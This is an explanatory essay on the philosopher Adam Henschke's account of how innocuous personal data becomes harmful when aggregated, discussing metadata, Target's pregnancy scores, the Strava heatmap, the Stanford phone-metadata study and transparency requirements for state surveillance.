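# Adam Henschke on how harmless personal data becomes harmful: aggregation, metadata and automated surveillance

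## Henschke's work and the puzzle of harmless personal data

Adam Henschke is an applied ethicist who works on information technology and national security. Much of his writing on surveillance concerns a puzzle about information that looks harmless. A phone company's record that one number rang another on a Tuesday evening reveals almost nothing about either person, and neither does a receipt for a jar of vitamins. If nobody would mind a stranger seeing such records, it is hard to say what is wrong with collecting them, even when an agency or a shop collects millions. The surveillance ethicist Kevin Macnish notes in his 2018 review of Henschke's first book that defenders of the intelligence agencies argue roughly this way. They say that the records invade privacy minimally or not at all, and that they help analysts understand terrorist networks.

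Henschke argues that judging each record separately misses what the records reveal together, so collecting them needs a justification even when each one is trivial or already public. The issue has become more practical since he first raised it, because AI search agents now let people with no technical training gather and combine scattered facts about someone, as the position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) warns.

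### Career and writings

Henschke traces *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (2017) to a period of study in Sweden in late 2006. He did most of the research as a doctoral student at Charles Sturt University's Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics in Australia, with John Weckert as his main supervisor, and then spent several years turning the dissertation into the book. When it came out, he was a lecturer at the National Security College of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and a research fellow with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. By 2021 he was a senior lecturer at the ANU's Crawford School of Public Policy. He has since moved to the Netherlands, and his University of Twente profile lists him as Research Director and Assistant Professor in the Philosophy Section.

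Henschke's interests now include cognitive warfare, public health and the care of veterans whom the military has enhanced, but he still works on technologies that collect data as a by-product of ordinary life. The University of Twente reported that on 30 September 2025 he gave a keynote on the ethics of smart homes, cars and cities at a networking event for its engineers, mathematicians and computer scientists.

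Besides the book, six shorter texts carry his thinking on privacy and state surveillance:

- *Designing for democracy* (2017), an article with the philosopher Scott Robbins on transparency in states that collect data in bulk.
- A 2018 chapter on proportionality and metadata in the volume *Intelligence and the function of government*, which The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* reviewed.
- *From secrecy to dignity* (2019), a policy paper for the National Security College on changing attitudes to privacy.
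- *Privacy, the internet of things and state surveillance* (2020), an article on systems that handle personal information with no human operator in contact with it.
- "From 'need to share' to 'need to care'", his chapter in Miller, Henschke and Feltes (2021), *Counter-Terrorism*, on the duty to take care with information.
- "Privacy as Digital Sovereignty", his chapter in *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* (2024), a book he wrote with Seumas Miller and three others.

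### One phone call

Suppose Nadia rings her brother at ten past eight on a Tuesday evening and they talk for four minutes. The content of the call is what they say to each other. The metadata is data about the call, including which two numbers it connected, when it began, how long it lasted and roughly where each phone was. *Computational privacy*, a work from the MIT Media Lab, describes mobile phone metadata as "information on how and when somebody calls or texts".

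Both the content and the metadata are personal information, meaning information that is about a particular person or that someone can link to one. The possibility of linking matters because the network's record may hold only numbers, not names. European data protection law similarly covers information relating to an "identified or identifiable natural person", a phrase that Mourby and Mackey take as their starting point in *Identity, Profiles and Pseudonyms in the Digital Environment*. People can be singled out even after their names are deleted. *Computational privacy* found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset and 90% of those in a credit card dataset.

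Nadia's call record is also innocuous, because taken alone it reveals nothing intimate or sensitive. The same is true of one purchase or one jogging route. A shop receipt is not strictly metadata, because it does not describe a communication, but writers on surveillance, including Macnish, often use the word for shopping records and much else. Henschke's puzzle concerns all innocuous information, but metadata made it a political question after Edward Snowden disclosed the US National Security Agency's collection programmes in 2013.

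### Privacy as secrecy

The most obvious objection to collecting such records appeals to privacy. Philosophers commonly distinguish two senses of privacy. Decisional privacy is the freedom to make intimate choices, such as those about contraception, without interference. Informational privacy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* defines it, concerns a person's interest in controlling access to information about herself. The puzzle is mainly about informational privacy.

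The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls that idea the secrecy paradigm, and Henschke's 2021 chapter uses his account of it. The idea descends from the ancient Greek division between political life and the household, in which the private is the opposite of the public. On this view, privacy protects what a person has concealed. Once other people know a fact about her, it is no longer concealed, so she has no privacy claim against someone who collects it.

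A runner who posts her route on a public fitness site has given up her claim to privacy. Nadia published nothing, but she is not much better placed, because the phone company already knows about her call and so, on a strict reading, the record of it is no secret either. Some observers go further and conclude that privacy is dead because people now share so much about themselves online.

Henschke thinks that conclusion is confused, and part of his reply is historical. When Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote "The Right to Privacy" in 1890, they were responding to the portable camera, a new technology that let almost anyone who could afford one photograph strangers. The modern liberal idea of privacy grew out of that technological threat. This one case shows only that people can respond to an invention by restating a right instead of dropping it. Whether they should do so again depends on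 what privacy protects besides secrets.

### Control, access, intimacy and flow

Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". This definition explains why a patient can tell her doctor a fact and still object when the doctor repeats it. The runner is a harder case, because she chose to post her route. A defender of the control view has to say that she agreed to show it to other runners but never decided what else strangers might do with it.

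Macnish, who wrote the review, has a rival theory. He grants that control matters morally but holds that privacy is better understood as a question of access. The two views differ on cases such as a letter that is delivered to the wrong house and never opened, where the sender has lost control of it but nobody has read it. A database of call records that no analyst has opened is much like that letter. The callers have already lost some privacy on the control view but not on the access view, and this disagreement matters more once software handles the records.

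Julie Inness ties privacy to intimacy. On her account, an act or decision is intimate when it draws its meaning and value from the person's love, liking or care. Intimacy depends on the person's attitude, so other people can know about the matter without making it less intimate. Henschke finds this useful because he sees the same pattern in security agencies, which mark certain information as sensitive because it is important and then handle it with corresponding care. But Inness's theory alone does little to solve the puzzle, since hardly anyone loves or cares about the record of a four-minute call. The theory explains why a pregnancy is private but not why a receipt for vitamins might be, so Henschke needs a separate argument, about what happens when someone combines such records, to connect the two.

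Helen Nissenbaum comes closer, arguing that people who mind the sharing of their information usually mind that it was shared in the wrong way or with the wrong people. Each social setting has its own norms for how information should move, which she describes with four parameters: the context, the actors, the attributes (the type of information) and the transmission principles (the terms on which it is passed on). In Nadia's case, the context is a telephone service, the actors are Nadia and the company, the attributes are numbers and times, and the terms are that the company holds them to bill her. If the company sells the record to her employer, the actors and the terms both change, which is enough for a complaint even though the record is neither secret nor intimate. The theory has more trouble with practices too new to have settled norms.

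Jeroen van den Hoven, another philosopher on whom Henschke relies, tries to avoid defining privacy. He asks why anyone should restrict access to personal data and gives four moral reasons: harm done by means of information, informational inequality, informational injustice, and encroachment on a person's moral autonomy. Only the first requires that someone be harmed. *From secrecy to dignity* likewise advises government departments that privacy concerns include inequalities and injustices that arise when an organisation uses information for something other than its original purpose.

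### Privacy as a bundle

Henschke treats privacy as a bundle of related concepts, some descriptive and some normative. He thinks the search for a single correct concept is part of what has gone wrong. He keeps secrecy in the bundle, along with control, access, intimacy, the appropriate flow of information, and the political idea of a zone that the government may not enter.

Pluralism about privacy helps with the puzzle because a failed secrecy claim no longer ends the discussion. The runner's route is not secret, but one can still ask whether it reached others on suitable terms or what it exposes about her. However, pluralism does not rank the concepts in the bundle. If the control view implies that the runner waived her claim and the flow view implies that she did not, pluralism alone cannot settle which view should prevail. In the 2021 chapter, Henschke handles this by choosing the concept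 that suits his purpose. He prioritises intimacy and sensitivity there because his topic is the attitude people should take to information.

Macnish also complains that the book's treatment of Solove, Nissenbaum and van den Hoven, on whom Henschke builds his account, is "almost entirely positive", whereas Macnish sees problems in all three. He thinks the resulting theory centres on information and secrecy, which suits Henschke's purpose but falls short of a complete account of privacy. The focus on secrecy is a little odd, given how hard Henschke later argued for looking past it.

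*From secrecy to dignity* adds the empirical claim that public attitudes are moving from a focus on secrecy towards controlling information and maintaining dignity. If so, public opinion is moving closer to Henschke's view. That would make his policy advice easier for people to accept, but it wouldn't show that the philosophy behind it is right.

### The 2017 book and virtual identity

In the second part of *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance*, which follows the chapters on privacy and property, Henschke argues that data do not stay isolated. He grants the sceptic that if data were isolated atoms, with no meaning except what an observer imposes on each, collecting trivial data would be morally benign. Drawing on neuroscience and on Luciano Floridi's philosophy of information, he argues that identity and information shape each other. Information about a person forms the observer's idea of who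 she is, and that idea affects what the observer makes of the next piece of information. One of his running examples is a CCTV operator. An operator who already takes a man for a thief will interpret his lingering by a door differently from one who takes him for a customer.

Henschke uses the term "virtual identity" for an image of a person assembled from aggregated information about her. The image can be highly revealing even when no single piece of information in it is, and for Henschke this is why the pieces matter morally. Those who hold the image may violate her privacy, misuse something that is in a sense her property, or alter her chances in life without her knowledge and in ways she cannot control. Henschke finds that John Locke's theory, which grounds ownership in labour, does not explain how anyone could own data about herself, so he supports the property claim with a lesser-known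 idea in Hegel, that nobody should lack the opportunity to possess what she needs to realise her individuality. He does not oppose surveillance as such. He opens the concluding chapter with a section headed "Surveillance Is Good", then asks what justifies a given use of personal information and how designers could build the answer into the technology.

### Macnish's review

Macnish's main objection is that Henschke's book makes little reference to surveillance studies, the largely social-scientific field that had worked on these questions for years. For example, scholars in that field already used the term "data double" for much the same thing as Henschke's "virtual identity", and a reader who knows only Henschke's term will miss their work on it. (Mourby and Mackey have a similar notion, "informational identity", which they define as the sum of all the information that can affect a person's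 rights.) Macnish also objects that the book leaves out Eric Stoddart, Gary Marx and David Lyon, who had written on surveillance and ethics before Henschke, and he judges the harms it identifies "not particularly novel".

Another gap, which he counts as minor, looks more serious. Henschke treats surveillance as a form of investigation and passes over Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, who understood it as a form of control. If they are right, surveillance can affect people before anyone has drawn a conclusion about them, because people who know they may be watched change what they do. A theory that locates the moral problem in what the combined data reveal will tend to leave out that effect.

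The complaint about novelty is less serious. Macnish says the book's conclusions may seem straightforward to some readers but that "all have been contested to varying degrees". The agencies' defence of metadata collection is one example of such disagreement. He expects many social scientists to think the harms too obvious to need a theory, but he values the book because Henschke supplies one, asking why anyone should take these harms seriously when they arise from acts that individually seem trivial and even justifiable. He calls it the first serious full-length philosophical study of surveillance and thinks it gives the field a grounding in metaphysics and epistemology that it had lacked.

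## How harmless pieces of data combine to cause harm

Henschke applies his claim about combined data to soldiers and spies in "From 'need to share' to 'need to care'", his chapter in the counter-terrorism volume by Miller, Henschke and Feltes. Until 2001, American security agencies followed a "need to know" policy, giving sensitive information only to people who had clearance and needed it for their duties. After the attacks of 11 September, investigators found that many of the hijackers had been on watch lists and that the agencies with those names had not passed them on. The agencies then moved to "need to share", and by 2017 more than four million people in the United States were eligible to see classified information. Henschke thinks the public went through a similar change, and now willingly publishes personal information on a far larger scale than old police states collected in their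 files.

The agencies wanted to share information because combining facts held in separate offices could reveal things no office could learn alone. Henschke worries that anyone else who obtains those facts, including an enemy, could combine them too.

### Anne, Barry and Claire

Henschke's main example is imaginary. Anne, a soldier at a base in a foreign conflict, goes for a morning jog with her friend Barry. She posts selfies of the two of them, uploads her run to a fitness network called JoggerLogger, and takes a shower.

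A smart meter reports the energy used to heat the shower so that the base can anticipate peaks. A spike of a certain size and length suggests that someone is showering. The vendor left the default passwords in place, so hackers can read the meter's reports. They can learn almost nothing from one shower, but the pattern over time can help them decide when to attack or guess when the people on the base are preparing an operation.

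The selfies put other people at risk. Anne wears a uniform and does not need to hide that she is a soldier. She does not know that Barry recruits foreign informants. An enemy officer photographs Anne, uses face recognition to find her on social media, and flags everyone who appears beside her, including Barry. The enemy now watches Barry more closely, which endangers the local people he is trying to recruit. He has been careful online since he started this work, but photographs from his training fifteen years ago still show him with Claire, who is now running a secret operation under a false name. Anne's selfie has put Claire's life at risk, although the two women may never have met.

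JoggerLogger gives soldiers, police and other security staff a 50% discount, so many of them use it. Clusters of joggers on its public map therefore tend to show where security staff work. An observer can infer this only by combining the map with knowledge of who the customers are.

### The argument in steps

The general argument behind the case has five steps:

1. Most facts about a person are innocuous when taken one at a time.
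2. Someone who combines and analyses many such facts can uncover intimate or sensitive information, or produce information that nobody had before.
3. A fact can be public and still fall under privacy, because privacy covers more than secrets.
4. People ought to treat intimate and sensitive information with care.
5. So they ought to treat innocuous information with care too, even when it is public, because of what others can make from it.

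Henschke compares the second step to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a portrait emerges only when someone puts the pieces together. The third step answers the objection that Anne gave up any claim when she posted her run. The argument hardly needs this step in her case, because her selfie endangers Claire whether or not anybody has a privacy claim over it, and the base's shower times are more a military secret than a private matter. Henschke treats "intimate" and "sensitive" as parallel terms, even though much sensitive information is kept secret to protect an operation or a state rather than a person with a privacy claim.

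The final step of the argument is the hardest to justify. A chemist has to guard an explosive, but that doesn't mean everyone has to guard each household product that could go into one. Henschke needs a further principle to show that the duty of care for a combination extends to its ingredients, and he takes one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. How well that principle fits depends partly on what each piece of information contributes.

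### An illustration with four purchases

To illustrate with an example that isn't Henschke's, suppose a shop has a million female customers, of whom 2% are pregnant. The shop sells four products, and 40% of pregnant customers buy each one, compared with 10% of the others, so pregnant customers are four times as likely to buy each product. Suppose also that purchases are independent within each group, so buying one product doesn't change the chance of buying another.

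| Customers who bought | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Share pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything or nothing | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2% |
| the first product | 8,000 | 98,000 | 7.5% |
| the first two | 3,200 | 9,800 | 25% |
| the first three | 1,280 | 980 | 57% |
| all four | 512 | 98 | 84% |

The odds that a customer is pregnant start at 1 to 49 and quadruple with each purchase, reaching 256 to 49 after the fourth. If the shop guessed that a customer was pregnant from one purchase alone, it would be wrong about twelve times in thirteen, which supports Henschke's first step. Yet every purchase multiplied the odds by the same amount, so the fourth looks decisive only because the other three came before it.

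Real purchases are rarely independent. People who take zinc for general fitness may also take magnesium. If customers always bought those two together, the second purchase would add no information, and a shopper with all four products would have a 57% chance of being pregnant, not 84%. If all four purchases came from a single habit, the figure would be 7.5%. An analyst who multiplies the separate figures anyway will be far too confident. Correlation can also make the evidence stronger than the separate figures suggest, as when pregnant women are almost the only people who buy two common products together.

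Even when the arithmetic is right, 98 of the 610 women with all four products are not pregnant. That matters little if the shop sends them a coupon. But if an employer passes one of them over for promotion because of the score, she suffers as much as if the guess were correct, and she can hardly rebut a belief that nobody has told her about. Henschke mostly writes of what analysis "reveals", which describes only true conclusions, but false ones can also harm the person they are about.

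### Target's pregnancy scores

Henschke gives an example involving the American retailer Target. In his telling, a teenage girl buys cocoa-butter lotion, a large purse, zinc and magnesium supplements and a bright blue rug, and her family then receives a package congratulating her on her pregnancy.

The original report, *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) in the *New York Times*, describes how Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, began with the company's baby-shower registry, where women had willingly given their due dates. He looked for changes in what they bought as the date approached, such as larger quantities of unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. He found about 25 products that together let him give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate when she was due. Applying the model to Target's regular female shoppers across the country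 gave him a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

Henschke's version combines three things that Duhigg kept separate. The basket of lotion, purse, supplements and rug and the 87% chance of pregnancy both belong to "Jenny Ward", a 23-year-old whom a Target employee invented as an illustration. The teenager comes from another anecdote, in which an angry father went to a store near Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs that Target had sent to his daughter, who was still at school. He later apologised because she turned out to be pregnant. Duhigg does not report what she had bought. Her mailer contained advertisements, not congratulations, and Pole had mentioned a congratulatory catalogue only as an example of what would make customers uncomfortable.

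Henschke cites a *Forbes* article by Kashmir Hill that only passed on Duhigg's reporting. Its headline, saying that Target had worked out the girl's pregnancy before her father did, set off what Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, calls a "huge media storm". Duhigg had the story from an employee who took part in the conversation, and even if it is accurate, nobody has shown that Pole's score triggered the mailing. Shops send baby advertisements to many households, and some of those households will include a pregnant teenager by chance. The blog Make Marketing History (2016) quotes an account that calls the link to the model "unsubstantiated", and *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), a later essay archived by the AI Incident Database, rejects the story outright. Target told Duhigg that almost all his statements contained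 inaccuracies but would not say which.

The anecdote is therefore weak evidence. The model is better attested, since Pole himself described it to Duhigg, but Duhigg gives no measured accuracy for it, and the 87% figure comes from the fictional example of Jenny Ward. The case is good evidence that a large retailer tried to infer pregnancy from mundane purchases and thought the results worth using, though how often it was right is unknown.

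After some women reacted badly to the advertisements, Target began mixing coupons for lawn mowers and wineglasses with those for nappies, so that the selection looked random. An executive told Duhigg that the coupons worked "as long as a pregnant woman thinks she hasn't been spied on". Henschke leaves this out, though it would have supported his argument better than the example of the teenager does.

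### Informational harm and the other reasons to protect data

Many women who used those coupons were probably glad of the discount, so it is not obvious that Target harmed them. Van den Hoven's first reason for restricting access to personal data was informational harm, which Claire would suffer if an enemy used the old photographs to find her. His other three reasons better explain what Target did wrong.

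One such harm is informational inequality. Target linked each shopper's purchases, card payments and emails to a personal code, and according to Duhigg it could buy further data, such as her job history or whether she had ever been bankrupt. A customer who does not know what data the company holds, or what they are worth, cannot bargain over them. Informational injustice arises when data from one area of life determine how someone fares in another, for example if a health insurer used vitamin receipts to set premiums. Encroachment on moral autonomy limits a person's freedom to shape her own life and choose how she presents herself before others form a fixed image of her. If the Minneapolis story is true, the daughter lost the choice of when and how to tell her father because of the mailer.

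Henschke lists all four reasons but bases the duty of care mainly on the fact that combined data can "enable harm". That reason is sufficient in the case of a military base but unnecessarily narrow for shops, which may treat a customer unfairly even if the customer is satisfied and has suffered no harm.

### The Strava heat map

JoggerLogger is a slightly altered version of a real case. In November 2017 the fitness network Strava published a Global Heatmap of where its users exercised. According to company figures reported by road.cc (2017), the map covered over a billion activities by more than ten million people and drew on 3 trillion points of latitude and longitude. A figure of 13 trillion also circulated, but that is the number of pixels, according to Trend Micro's *Strava Publishes Heatmap, Inadvertently Exposes Military Sites*. The data covered 2015 to September 2017, according to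 The Japan Times (2018).

The military problem became widely known only in late January 2018, when Nathan Ruser pointed out on Twitter that US bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable". The Register's *All your base are belong to us* (2018) describes him as an international security student at the Australian National University. Soldiers' runs in North America or Europe blend in with everyone else's, but in a war zone, as Fortune (2018) explained, soldiers and aid workers were almost the only people likely to be wearing fitness trackers, so their routes stood out.

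Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) notes that satellite images already showed most of these sites. The map added human activity, and could even show the patrol path of a single soldier who had recorded it on the app. The hackers in Henschke's example learn the same kind of thing from the showers.

Strava already let users keep their workouts private, and WGBH (2018) reported that the Pentagon first responded by considering new training and policies. In August 2018, the Pentagon banned apps and devices with location features in operational areas. Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, describes a Sky News investigation that still found more than 1,300 Strava users logging workouts at US military sites in and around the Middle East, many of which Iran later attacked. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, troops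 stopped posting runs in March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, and started again in April. According to 红星新闻's *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026), a Chinese news report, 76% of the runs there began or ended at the same barracks. An Iranian missile attack on the base's housing in July killed three soldiers.

The match is striking, but it does not prove that Iran used the runs. Iran has not confirmed this, and an unnamed US official denied that data tracking played a significant part in the attacks. Iran also had other sources. It was asking people in Jordan and Kuwait to report American movements, and it reportedly tracked soldiers' phones through a weakness in roaming agreements. The investigation does establish that the troops' own posts gave away where many of them were staying. The wider worry also has some official support. Satter (2026) writes in *US troops are reportedly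 being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* that military officials had received reports of adversaries using location data that anyone can buy to target deployed forces.

Data can sometimes cause harm without being aggregated. In March 2026 a French sailor posted runs from the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, which gave away the ship's exact position. A jogging route is innocuous for most people, but his was sensitive from the start because of where he was running. Henschke's first step is therefore a generalisation with exceptions, and someone who sees only the record may not be able to identify them.

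### Who is at fault

Henschke thinks that people who judge each piece of data separately make what Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, called a "mistake in our moral mathematics". Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody when considered alone can still be wrong, because it may be "one of a set of acts that will together harm other people". He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and it would be absurd to excuse each torturer because his own contribution was imperceptible. The four purchases are similar, because anyone who dismisses each one as trivial will miss the 84% figure.

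However, Henschke applies Parfit's idea about acts to data. Parfit's torturers cause pain simply by pressing their buttons, whereas purchases and selfies usually harm nobody until another person decides to combine them. The fault may therefore lie with that person rather than with those who supplied the data.

The case against the aggregator is stronger. Target collected the records, built the score and mailed the coupons as a single project, so defending the company one receipt at a time would ignore most of what it did. This conclusion barely relies on Parfit, because it only requires considering a company's own acts together.

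Parfit's principle is hard to apply to the people who share their data. A shopper who buys lotion exposes mainly herself, and Parfit's concern is harm to others. The women on Target's registry come closer to his case, because Pole used the due dates they volunteered to learn how to identify pregnant women who had told the company nothing. It would still be odd to blame the women on the registry. They had no reason to expect that use, and Parfit's fuller statement of the principle covers only people who know that they would together cause suffering and believe that enough others will act the same way.

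Anne also lacks much of that knowledge. She does not know what Barry does, let alone that Claire exists, and nothing suggests that she knows about the meter's passwords. She can still be negligent, because the ordinary standard for negligence does not require her to predict in detail what others will infer. A driver who speeds past a school is negligent even if he cannot foresee which child he will hit. Anne can foresee that pictures taken on a base may identify colleagues who would rather stay unidentified, and that is enough to make posting them careless. Soldiers who share their runs today have even less excuse, since RUSI's *Strava users sharing sensitive data from US bases targeted by Iran* (2026) quotes a description of the problem as "very well-documented" for over eight years. However, Anne was not careless about the shower if she had never heard of the password.

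The standard is less workable for civilians. Almost any fact could expose someone when combined with another, so a duty to guard against every combination would make ordinary life impossible. A duty to guard only against foreseeable combinations would be manageable, but it would miss the surprising inferences that make aggregation dangerous. Henschke does not say how far the duty should extend. Most plausibly, the care required of people should depend on what they can foresee, which puts most of the burden on those who combine the data, because they choose what to look for.

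### What the duty of care requires

Henschke draws four implications, some better supported than others. The first is that individuals should take care over what they post about themselves and what they let companies and governments do with it. Strava similarly told Sky News that it expects "people working in sensitive professions to leverage the controls available to them". Events since 2018 give little reason to rely on individual caution. Even if most troops obey the rules, a few who do not can reveal where everyone sleeps. Privacy controls also do not help when the software is at fault. The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months through popular travel* (2026) reports that outsiders could trace more than 30 service members through the travel app Polarsteps, whose underlying system exposed far more data than ordinary users could see.

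The second implication concerns other people's information. Henschke argues from consistency that if we don't want others to look up and use intimate facts about us, we should not do it to them, even when the facts are public. This argument alone gives no reason to hold back to someone who doesn't mind exposure. Inness's account of intimacy covers that case, because on her view the other person's attitude to the information counts, rather than the onlooker's.

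Henschke's third point is that people in national security need to take special care with their own information. He extends this to those who buy equipment, which is perhaps his most practical suggestion. A procurement officer who refuses meters with default passwords protects Anne, who doesn't need to know anything about them.

Finally, he holds that security agencies must justify their use of innocuous or public information and accept independent oversight of it, possibly through warrants. He allows that a serious enough threat can override privacy. The agencies' own rules give some support to his demand for justification. If a government forbids its soldiers to share their jogging routes because an enemy could learn from them, it cannot defend collecting its citizens' records by calling such information trivial.

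## Metadata, bulk collection and the justification states owe

American officials defended collecting phone records in similar terms in 2013. Edward Snowden, who worked for a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, had given journalists documents showing that the agency gathered the phone records of millions of Verizon customers every day. The documents also described taps on the internet's fibre-optic cables and access to the servers of companies such as Google and Facebook. President Obama replied that the NSA was "not looking at content", and Senator Dianne Feinstein told reporters that "this is just metadata". When the American Civil Liberties Union sued, a federal judge dismissed its fears about what the records might reveal as a "parade of horribles". Another judge thought the programme was probably unconstitutional because the records reflected people's family, political and religious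 lives. Mutchler (2014) pointed out in *MetaPhone* that this dispute was fundamentally factual, so it was possible to check who was right.

The officials defended the phone-records programme by claiming that nobody listened to the calls and that people lose little privacy if nobody listens. Few critics denied the first claim. American law also relied on the second, letting agencies obtain metadata more easily than content partly on the assumption that metadata would not reveal sensitive details.

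### What the volunteers' phones revealed

Patrick Mutchler, Jonathan Mayer and John Mitchell tested that assumption at Stanford University. Volunteers installed an app that sent the researchers the numbers, times and lengths of past calls and texts, but none of the content. More than 800 people supplied records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016).

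Mutchler and Mayer published interim results in 2014, when they had 546 participants. They searched two public directories, Yelp and Google Places, for the 33,688 numbers these people had been in contact with, and could identify 18% of them. They then marked the organisations whose business was sensitive. Of the participants, 57% had been in contact with a health service, 40% with a financial service and 10% with a lawyer's office or other legal service. The app also collected religion from Facebook profiles. Fifteen participants had both stated their religious position there and been in contact with a religious organisation. The researchers guessed that each belonged to the religion whose organisations he or she called most, and the profiles showed that they were right about 11 of the 15.

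Patterns of calls revealed more. One participant had spoken at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy and made short calls to a reporting line for a heart monitor. Another had repeatedly called a shop specialising in AR semi-automatic rifles and a rifle manufacturer's customer service line. Public sources confirmed that the first had a heart condition and the second owned a rifle. The researchers also inferred that a third participant had multiple sclerosis, and they described a fourth who called her sister early one morning and a Planned Parenthood clinic two days later. They chose not to ask these two for confirmation because the matters were so sensitive. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) lists multiple sclerosis and abortion among the things the research identified, although the researchers had established neither.

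The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016), and eleven correct guesses out of fifteen are weak evidence of how often such inferences are right in general. But two confirmed cases are enough to refute the officials' suggestion that call records could not expose anything sensitive. Like the French sailor's run, a single call to a clinic or a support line can also be revealing before anyone combines it with other data.

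The NSA was allowed to examine records up to two "hops" from a suspect, meaning those of the suspect's contacts and their contacts. The limit had previously been three hops. The researchers also estimated from the volunteers' data that an investigation starting with a single number could reach roughly 25,000 people within two hops.

Officials can also extend the defence to more kinds of data by using the term "metadata" broadly. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* finds the appeal to metadata at least partly flawed, both because software is good at finding patterns in such data and because people apply the term so liberally. A claim about metadata that sounds reasonable for the length of a phone call may be false for a month of location records.

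### Sorell's doubts about intrusion

The philosopher Tom Sorell accepts that metadata might expose an affair or a gambling habit, but in *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination* he denies that bulk collection is especially intrusive. Like Macnish, he ties privacy to access. Analysts have far more data than they can look at, so he compares most stored phone records to letters that an earthquake has buried under tons of rock. He adds that a link between two numbers, unlike a camera hidden in a bedroom, gives an analyst no experience of anyone's home, body or conversation.

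He also rejects the comparison with the Stasi, the East German secret police. The Stasi relied on 250,000 to 500,000 informants, who passed on gossip about colleagues and relatives. It used this information to enforce a political orthodoxy. The NSA looked for links to terrorist suspects and seldom acted on what it found.

Sorell's argument works well for records that nobody looks at, but less well once an analyst takes an interest in someone. He compares linking phone numbers to listing the occupants of neighbouring houses. Such a list does not show who has been ringing a cardiologist, however, and the Stanford researchers needed little more than public directories to find that out.

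Sorell objects to bulk collection mainly because legislators find it so hard to oversee, and he uses Philip Pettit's idea of domination to explain why this matters. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices with impunity, even if it never does. A slave whose owner happens to be kind or busy may do much as he likes, but he is still not free. Sorell thinks the NSA dominated only a tiny fraction of Americans, those whom the data happened to link to a suspect. That estimate seems too low by Pettit's definition, which depends on what an agency could do. If oversight is weak, the agency has this power over everyone whose records it can search, and nobody knows in advance whose number will turn up two hops from a suspect.

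### Ensurance and assurance

In *Designing for democracy*, Robbins and Henschke are also more concerned with power than with intrusion. The full argument appears in a version of the article that forms a chapter of Robbins's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (Robbins, 2021). It begins with a warning from Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, that the United States was not a police state but now had the infrastructure of one. Robbins and Henschke grant that America and Britain are nothing like North Korea, but they think surveillance technology has changed the relationship between citizens and the state, because the state has learned far more about its citizens while they have learned hardly anything more about it. They call this gap an informational deficit.

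The deficit matters because a liberal democracy is supposed to represent its citizens. Citizens who object to what the government does in their name can withdraw their support, but only if they know what it is doing. Robbins and Henschke therefore ask how engineers and officials could build representation into surveillance systems. They use Value Sensitive Design, a method in which designers start with a moral value, work out what properties a system needs to serve it, and turn those properties into technical requirements.

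They propose two such properties, ensurance and assurance. Ensurance is whatever prevents the state from sliding into authoritarianism, including rules about who may use the data and for what. Assurance is the citizens' well-founded confidence that those protections exist. A country can have ensurance without assurance if its safeguards work but nobody outside the agencies knows about them.

Assurance matters partly because of the chilling effect, in which a policy aimed at one activity deters people from another that the law protects. Someone may stay away from a lawful protest group because she thinks the government is recording its members' calls. Robbins and Henschke cite a Pew Research Center poll in which a quarter of Americans said that government surveillance had changed how they used technology, and they conclude that the chilling effect had reached that many people. The poll does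 not quite show this, since someone who switched to a more secure messaging app has changed how she uses technology without giving up anything she was entitled to do.

This is also awkward for anyone who favours transparency, because a perfectly secret programme would chill nobody. Snowden's disclosures presumably caused much of the change that Pew measured. Robbins and Henschke would answer that people stay chilled because they know about the surveillance but not about its limits. That is plausible, but it implies that disclosing a programme without credible limits could make matters worse.

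### What keeps citizens in the dark

Robbins and Henschke value transparency only as a means, so they want agencies to disclose enough to support ensurance and assurance, but not everything. They identify two obstacles to this disclosure.

The first is technical opacity, where most people cannot understand the equipment. Senator Ted Stevens, who voted on laws about the internet, called it "a series of tubes". To judge the NSA's cable taps, citizens would need to know how much traffic passes through them, how the agency filters it and how much of their data it collects. The second is algorithmic opacity, where even experts cannot explain an output. When Google's program AlphaGo chose a move in the board game Go, its programmers could not explain why.

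From this they derive three main requirements:

- The system must allow auditors, or software, to find and remove citizens' data that it has collected incidentally, and to report how much there was.
- It must be possible to report how well the programme prevents terrorism.
- Governments must not leave moral decisions, such as putting someone on a no-fly list, to an algorithm that cannot explain its output, and they must publish this rule.

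The first requirement has a drawback, because an auditor who wants to delete citizens' records must first work out which records belong to citizens, which means finding out more about the people concerned. It also does not protect foreigners, because the argument is based on representation and a government does not represent the people it spies on abroad. If those people have a claim against the government, it must have another basis, such as the duty of care in Henschke's later chapter.

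### Assurance when methods stay secret

An intelligence agency cannot tell the public which phone numbers it is watching, but it could still reveal much about how its surveillance is run. Sorell distinguishes operational secrecy, which hides the details of a particular investigation at least until it is over, from programme secrecy, which hides a whole system's existence, workings or cost. A plotter who learns that his phone is tapped will stop using it, but he gains much less from learning that a law allows tapping, who has to approve it and how often they refuse. Robbins and Henschke's requirements fit this distinction, since they cover totals and rules but not the details of any particular plot.

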